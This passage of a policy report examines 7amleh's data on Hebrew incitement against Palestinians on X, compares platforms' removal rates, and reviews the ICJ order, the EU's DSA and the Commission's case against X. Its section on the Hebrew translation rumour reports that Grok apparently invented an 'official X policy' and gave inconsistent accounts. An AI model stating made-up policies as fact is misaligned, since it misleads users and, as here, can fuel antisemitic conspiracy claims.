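X had more than twice as many cases as Meta in 7amleh's October 2024 report. By May 2025 Meta had many more cases than X, and in December it had more than twice as many. With only a few hundred reports a month, one active volunteer changing platforms can cause a shift this large. By December 7amleh was also less willing to treat X as an exception. Qadi lists X with Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn among the platforms that removed or restricted Palestinian content in 2025.

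### The 2026 election

In its study of the Israeli election of 27 October 2026, 7amleh reported incitement and racism as a share of posts and comments instead of a raw total. It collected 30,808 Hebrew posts and 12,037 Arabic posts, along with their comments, from Facebook, X and TikTok from 1 August until election day. A language model analysed them, and people reviewed part of the sample. Of the Hebrew posts and comments, 6.7% contained incitement or racism against Palestinian citizens of Israel. The common forms were accusations of disloyalty or support for terrorism, racist stereotypes, talk of an "internal enemy", and calls for expulsion or violence.

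Hostility was much more common in content about Palestinians' share of political power. Hostile rhetoric appeared in 43% of the Hebrew content about whether Arab parties should join a governing coalition. Hostile rhetoric is probably a broader category than incitement or racism, since people ordinarily use harsh language to oppose parties during elections.

The 6.7% figure is more informative than the 12 million because readers can tell what it is a share of. 7amleh reported a higher figure for 2019, one in eleven (9%), but that was a share of posts about Arabs, and most election posts are presumably about something else. The 6.7% combines all three platforms, so it can't show whether X was worse than Facebook or TikTok.

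### Removal rates for antisemitic posts

To compare how platforms enforce their rules, researchers need to collect posts that break them and count how many are removed. CyberWell does this for antisemitism in English and Arabic. Its cause is different from 7amleh's, and it has no obvious reason to favour 7amleh's conclusions about X. Software finds candidate posts, analysts check them against the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, and CyberWell reports those that meet it. The removal rates for 2024 and 2025 come from CyberWell's *The State of Online Antisemitism 2025*, and those for Arabic come from its *"Son of a Jew" as a Slur* (2026), which examined posts using the phrase as an insult.

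| Platform | 2024 | 2025 | Arabic slur, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 65.1% | 88.8% | 80% |
| Meta | 49.5% | 57.3% | 59% |
| YouTube | 17.5% | 34.2% | no posts found |
| X | 54.2% | 29.5% | 0% |

In 2024, when 7amleh said X did not moderate violent Hebrew content at all, X removed more than half of the antisemitic posts CyberWell tracked, a higher rate than Meta's. X could therefore still enforce its rules. If it ignored Hebrew posts against Palestinians, the reason must be the language or the subject, not a general refusal to delete posts.

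The language explanation has some support. Andre'ev and colleagues found that in September 2023, platforms removed 24% of the rule-breaking posts CyberWell reported in English but only 13% of those in Arabic. By June 2024, the rates were 29% and 21%. After CyberWell warned X about a hashtag praising Hitler, X blocked searches for it in English but not for the same phrase in Arabic, even though it had evidently decided that the phrase broke its rules. Hebrew has even fewer reviewers and could easily be neglected in the same way, but this is an inference because CyberWell doesn't test Hebrew.

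X's removal rate then fell from 54% to 29% in a year, while the other platforms improved. CyberWell links the fall to X's growing preference for limiting a post's reach over removing it. In the Arabic sample, X removed none of the posts and restricted the visibility of only 15%. But that sample had only "dozens" of posts across four platforms. If 20 of them were on X, finding none removed would be compatible with a true removal rate as high as 14%. Most of the posts were also insults, and only 12% of the sample called for or justified violence, so the result is weak evidence of how X treats threats.

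In January 2025, Meta relaxed its rules and said its automated systems would concentrate on the most serious violations. 7amleh warned that more hate speech would stay up as a result, but the removal rate CyberWell recorded for Meta rose that year. CyberWell has privileged access to Meta's moderators, so ordinary users may have had a different experience.

That route also weakens the comparison with X. CyberWell is a trusted partner of Meta and TikTok, which lets it send posts straight to their moderators, and it became one for YouTube late in 2025. It has no such arrangement with X. CyberWell warns in *The State of Online Antisemitism in 2024* (2025) that its removal rates may be higher than an ordinary user would see. The fall on X is more reliable, since CyberWell had no special channel there in either year.

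In a test closer to an ordinary user's experience, the World Jewish Congress examined 754 antisemitic posts from February 2025 to April 2026 that Jewish communities had submitted, and found 81% still online in May. *Social Media Fails to Curb Rising Antisemitism* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that TikTok had removed 64% of its share of the posts, Facebook 13.9%, and no other major platform more than 15%. Formally reporting a post made almost no difference. 19.5% of reported posts were taken down, compared with 18.2% of the rest, though some users may have deleted their own posts.

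Facebook and Twitter were just as close before Musk bought Twitter. In a 2021 test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported antisemitic posts through ordinary accounts. According to the BBC's *Anti-Semitic social posts 'not taken down' in 80% of cases*, Facebook acted on 14 of 129 and Twitter removed 15 of 137, or 11% each. Since then, TikTok has moved well ahead of X in acting on reports from users without a direct line to the moderators, while Facebook has hardly changed.

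## 7amleh's appeals to X and to regulators

7amleh first appealed to X during the war on 12 October 2023, five days after the Hamas attack, when Nashif warned that the Hebrew tweets it was counting could lead to attacks on Palestinians. The next day, dozens of civil society groups issued a joint statement, published by the free-expression organisation Article 19 as *Gaza*, urging technology companies to "immediately take strict measures" to protect their users. The groups also complained of growing discrimination against Palestinian content, so from the first week the appeals asked platforms to remove more of some posts and fewer of others.

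On 7 February 2024 the Palestinian Digital Rights Coalition wrote to X, Meta, Telegram and TikTok. It addressed the X letter to Linda Yaccarino, then the company's chief executive. 7amleh's *Palestinian Digital Rights Coalition Demands Action from Online Platforms* (2024) summarises the coalition's argument that senior Israeli officials had used the platforms to incite genocide in Gaza and that the companies were still distributing such posts. The coalition wanted "immediate and concrete steps" against them.

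The position paper on X, which Abukhater wrote for 7amleh the following month, has the detailed demands. X should:

- build software that detects hostile Hebrew effectively, and employ staff who know the languages and the politics behind the posts
- bring back the Trust and Safety Council
- give users a clear way to appeal, with prompt and detailed reasons for each decision
- offer researchers and civil society groups free or affordable access to its data
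- preserve posts that may document war crimes, even when a government or an automated system would remove them
- disclose the takedown requests it receives from governments, including those it complies with voluntarily.

Some posts that 7amleh wants removed are also evidence. On 17 November 2023 the deputy speaker of Israel's parliament wrote "Burn Gaza now" on X, and two months later South Africa used the post in its genocide case against Israel. X could hide such a post and keep a copy for investigators, but Abukhater doesn't say who would hold the copies or who could see them.

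7amleh had documented several cases in which X made users delete graphic images of casualties in Gaza before they could get back into their accounts. In January 2024, X changed its policy to put a warning on unlabelled graphic images instead of forcing users to delete them. Nothing suggests that 7amleh's appeals prompted the change.

### What the International Court of Justice decided

The coalition based its letter on the International Court of Justice's order of 26 January 2024 in South Africa's case. The court did not determine "the plausibility that Israel is carrying out genocide", though 7amleh says it did and Abukhater uses almost the same words.

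South Africa had asked for provisional measures, which are temporary orders that protect the parties' rights until the court judges the case. To grant them, the court must find that it appears to have jurisdiction, that the rights claimed are plausible, and that those rights face an urgent risk of irreparable harm. The International Court of Justice (2024) found it plausible that Palestinians in Gaza have a right to protection from genocide, and that this right faced a real and imminent risk. It left the question of whether Israel had violated the Genocide Convention for a later stage of the case. BBC's *Former head of ICJ explains ruling on genocide case against Israel* reports that Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, said after she retired that the court had not ruled on whether the claim of genocide was plausible.

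The two readings differ less than it may sound. The court held that at least some of the alleged acts appeared capable of falling under the convention, and it relied on the scale of death and destruction and on officials' statements when it found the right plausible. But anyone who knew the order only from 7amleh's account would think the court had assessed the genocide accusation itself and found it credible.

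7amleh also says the court referred to concern among UN bodies about genocidal rhetoric from officials "as well as some professional groups and public figures", but the court quoted only the part about senior government officials.

The order contains better material for a complaint about X than either of the coalition's overstatements. The statements the court quoted include a post on X from 13 October 2023 by Israel Katz, then energy minister. Katz wrote that Israel would destroy Hamas, ordered all civilians in Gaza to leave, and added that "they" would get no water or batteries "until they leave the world". It is unclear whether "they" means Hamas or the civilians. The court ordered Israel, by sixteen votes to one, to prevent and punish direct and public incitement to genocide against Palestinians in Gaza. Aharon Barak, the judge Israel had appointed for the case, voted in favour. Israel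 had pointed out that its attorney general was treating calls to harm civilians as possible crimes, and the court welcomed such steps but found them insufficient. The court also ordered Israel, by fifteen votes to two, to preserve evidence.

The order places all these duties on Israel and none on X. 7amleh's case against the company therefore has to rely on other standards, such as X's own rules or the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are non-binding and say companies should avoid contributing to abuses. Incitement to genocide is also much narrower than what 7amleh counts as incitement. A post hoping that someone in Gaza dies breaks X's rules, but few such posts would meet the convention's test.

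### How X responded

X has mostly ignored the complaints. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which asks companies to reply to allegations against them, wrote to X on 18 October 2023 about Hebrew hate speech and restrictions on Palestinian accounts, and widened the request two days later. The centre reports in *X Corp did not respond to allegations of contributing to hate speech* that X did not reply.

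UN human rights experts wrote to X, Meta, Google and Telegram in April 2024 about incitement and the censorship of Palestinians. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN experts urge X (formerly Twitter), Meta, Telegram & Google to address* (2024) lists public replies from Google and from Meta, which responded that August, but none from X.

Meta executives met 7amleh and other groups in February 2024 and later sent a formal answer to the groups' follow-up letter, according to 7amleh's *Civil Society Statement in Response to Meta's Letter* (2024). Meta has therefore been easier to talk to than X, even though 7amleh accuses Meta of more censorship. X's staff cuts are one likely reason.

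X did answer the European Commission. In October 2023 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the DSA, warned X that it appeared to be spreading illegal content and disinformation in the EU. Yaccarino replied that X had "removed hundreds of Hamas-affiliated accounts". Abukhater quotes this passage, which does not mention Hebrew posts. In a later statement of principle, Yaccarino rejected a future that depended on "gatekeepers and moderators" and said she chose "information independence".

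Musk was less consistent about free speech. In November 2023, two days after a controversy over his support for an antisemitic post, he announced that the word "decolonization" and the slogan "from the river to the sea" implied genocide and that using them would lead to suspension. Abukhater objects that many Palestinians use the slogan to express hope for equality and freedom. X had not carried out the threat by the time Abukhater wrote, but he had reason to worry about a platform whose owner could announce a speech ban in a post.

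### The rumour about Hebrew translation

X very probably had no policy of disabling automatic translation of Hebrew posts to hide incitement from the rest of the world, though many users came to believe in November 2025 that it did. The Forward's *Grok said Hebrew translation was disabled on X* traces the story to a post advertising a pop single, "I, Butterfly". The post mixed Hebrew and English and contained no hate speech. Someone who tried to translate it got an error message from Apple's translation tool on the iPhone, which had probably failed because of the mixed alphabets. An account called Red Pill Media shared a screenshot of the message and claimed that X had removed Hebrew translation because Jews were calling for genocide.

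A user then asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, for an explanation. Grok answered that X had disabled Hebrew translation because inaccurate translations often spread "inflammatory or policy-violating content" to a global audience. Israel Hayom's *The strange case of X and Hebrew policy* (2025) reports that when the newspaper asked whether this was X's policy, Grok called it "an official X policy" and said it followed from engineering analysis, not from an order by Musk. X itself had not commented. The newspaper noted that Hebrew posts still seemed to have the usual translation button and that Grok might have made the policy up.

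Other outlets were less careful. Elhusseiny (2025), in *Grok Suspends Hebrew Translations on X*, reported the switch-off as fact based on Grok's statement. The same article notes that when Grok gave a reason for its suspension from X that August, Musk replied that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended", which is a good reason to doubt its account of X's translation policy.

Grok's explanations were also inconsistent. It told some users that X had disabled Hebrew translation across the platform, but in al-bab's *How X got into a muddle over 'inflammatory' posts in Hebrew* (2025), it defended a policy of withholding translation only from posts that software had classed as inflammatory. Al-bab found that translation failed for some Hebrew posts over several days and then worked again, which one confusing pop song doesn't fully explain. X may have had a temporary fault, but the only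 evidence that anyone there chose to block Hebrew is what Grok wrote. Social Media Today reported that X has since offered automatic translation, powered by Grok, to all users worldwide.

The rumour itself caused harm. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Misinformation on X Quickly Morphs Into Antisemitic Narratives* counted more than 200,000 posts about it, many of which claimed that Jews controlled X or enjoyed special protection there. One user quoted by Israel Hayom accused Musk of helping Israel to hide "19,000 posts inciting violence". That number matches 7amleh's count from the first week of the war, which was being presented two years later as evidence of a cover-up.

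### How EU law could reach a post written in Israel

The DSA protects users in the EU, wherever a post's author lives. Once a platform knows that a post is illegal under EU or member-state law, it must act quickly. The Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

If a user in Tel Aviv writes in Hebrew that Palestinians should be killed, a Palestinian in Berlin could report the post as illegal under German law, and X would have to deal with the report. X would only have to block the post where it is illegal, but according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2024), in *Palestinian Digital Rights and the Extraterritorial Impact*, platforms tend to check reports against their own rules first and can remove a post worldwide if it breaks them.

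7amleh could also base appeals on the risk assessments that the DSA requires of X. Domínguez de Olazábal finds nothing in the DSA that excludes risks from outside the EU, as long as they can be connected to people inside it. X would therefore have to consider Hebrew incitement that led to attacks on Palestinians in Europe. Harm to a villager in the West Bank is much harder to bring under the law. Domínguez de Olazábal acknowledges that the DSA deals with problems only where they materialise, and asks platforms to follow the broader UN principles as well. The DSA therefore largely fails to cover the violence that worries 7amleh most, although a report from Berlin could still lead to the removal of a post that might contribute to it.

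### Did EU pressure silence Palestinians?

7amleh also fears the DSA's effect on Palestinian speech. In the April 2024 paper, Domínguez de Olazábal argues that EU officials applied the law with a bias after 7 October. Breton warned X, Meta and TikTok without mentioning Palestinians, and Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, mentioned terrorists and antisemitic content but not incitement against Palestinians. A platform that fears a fine will delete anything doubtful, often with software that can't distinguish support for a terrorist group from news about it. Because the platform is applying its own rules, it removes lawful posts outside Europe too.

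The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. 7or received 127 reports of violations in the EU between 7 October 2023 and late January 2024. Users could not tell 7or that they were in Europe until the first week of that October, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Human Rights Watch documented 1,049 cases of removed or suppressed content on Meta's platforms in October and November 2023, just over 100 of them in EU countries. European pressure could have indirectly caused some of the rest, but Meta had been removing too much Arabic content for years before the DSA applied. Domínguez de Olazábal also cites 249 removal orders that Germany's federal police issued in the last months of 2023 under the EU's separate regulation on terrorist content, which gives platforms one hour to comply.

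7amleh's figures for X are evidence against the idea that the threat of fines drove the removals. Breton warned X as well as Meta and TikTok, and the Commission opened a formal case against X that December. If the threat was driving removals, X should have removed plenty of Palestinian content, yet 7amleh received very few reports of censorship there in 2023. X may have resisted the pressure, or the low count may reflect who uses the platform. Either way, the DSA doesn't explain why Meta's platforms restricted so much more. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that the platforms' own worldwide practices were also a cause.

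### Asking for more removal and warning against it

7amleh can without contradiction ask X to remove posts that break its rules, such as a call to burn a village, and to leave up posts that don't, such as a journalist's photograph of a bombed building. *The Digital Services Act and Palestinian Digital Rights* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2023) already reported that platforms had removed lawful Palestinian posts while giving unsatisfactory answers to reports of incitement against Palestinians. The 2024 paper calls this "selective pressure" and treats it as discrimination. On that view, X should apply the same rule to everyone.

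7amleh asks X for a Hebrew classifier, but it also warns that automated moderation misreads context and magnifies bias, and those faults aren't limited to Arabic. If X deleted every Hebrew post flagged by a classifier like 7amleh's own, it could remove a great many innocent ones. The demand makes sense only if the classifier picks out posts for people to check, and X would need many more Hebrew-speaking moderators for that. Abukhater does ask for staff with the right language and knowledge, so the two demands belong together. X would do damage if it met only the cheaper one, the classifier.

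Speed raises the same difficulty. The joint statement of October 2023 called for immediate and strict measures. Six months later, Domínguez de Olazábal criticised regulators for putting speed ahead of care, arguing that hurried moderators remove legitimate posts. Both concerns are reasonable in a war, but a platform has to choose how long to spend on a doubtful post, and 7amleh hasn't said whether it would rather X left harmful posts up too long or removed legitimate ones.

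A platform that applied 7amleh's broad definition of incitement evenly would remove Arabic posts celebrating attacks on Israelis along with Hebrew posts celebrating deaths in Gaza. Abukhater wants to protect journalism that mentions banned groups or shows graphic scenes, which is compatible with such a rule. He also asks X to fight antisemitism in every language. But 7amleh has not tested whether its definition would remove Palestinian speech that it wants to protect. Applying the definition to Arabic posts about Israelis would be a good way to test this.

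The 2024 paper is similarly ambivalent about "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must handle first under the DSA. Domínguez de Olazábal warns that police forces and groups that treat criticism of Israel as antisemitism could use this status to suppress lawful speech. But the paper also recommends that national regulators consider groups that understand the Palestinian context well for the same role. 7amleh therefore objects more to who gets the status than to the status itself. In January 2024, Article 19 and the digital rights group Access Now made a less risky request, asking EU regulators to consult civil society groups from outside the EU on how to apply the law.

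### The Commission's case against X

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the DSA on 18 December 2023, covering its handling of illegal content and its transparency. Domínguez de Olazábal hoped the outcome would help clarify 7amleh's concerns, since parts of the case dealt with what happened on X after 7 October.

So far the case has produced a decision on transparency. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for selling blue checks in a way that could deceive users, keeping an inadequate public record of its advertisements, and obstructing researchers' access to public data. X is contesting the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the challenge. On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to remedy the breaches behind the fine, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte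 des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

Neither the fine nor the plan settles the part of the case about illegal content, and it is unclear whether the Commission has dealt with that part separately. There is no public sign that Hebrew incitement has figured in the case. Breton's warning to X did not mention Palestinians, according to Abukhater, and none of the three breaches concerns how X moderates Hebrew. The Commission has taken up the reporting of illegal posts with Meta. Meta promised to make it easier for EU users of Facebook and Instagram to report such posts and to challenge moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

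Two of the breaches are relevant to 7amleh's work. The Commission objected to the sale of blue checks, a change that Abukhater thought had helped independent Palestinian journalists reach readers. The other breach, over access to data, matters more because 7amleh had asked for access and the cost had already limited how many posts it could collect. Domínguez de Olazábal urges civil society groups to apply for the access that the DSA promises to approved researchers. But an application to study incitement in Hebrew would probably need to show a risk to people in the EU, so 7amleh might not get the data it needs to study attacks in the West Bank even if the remedy worked well.
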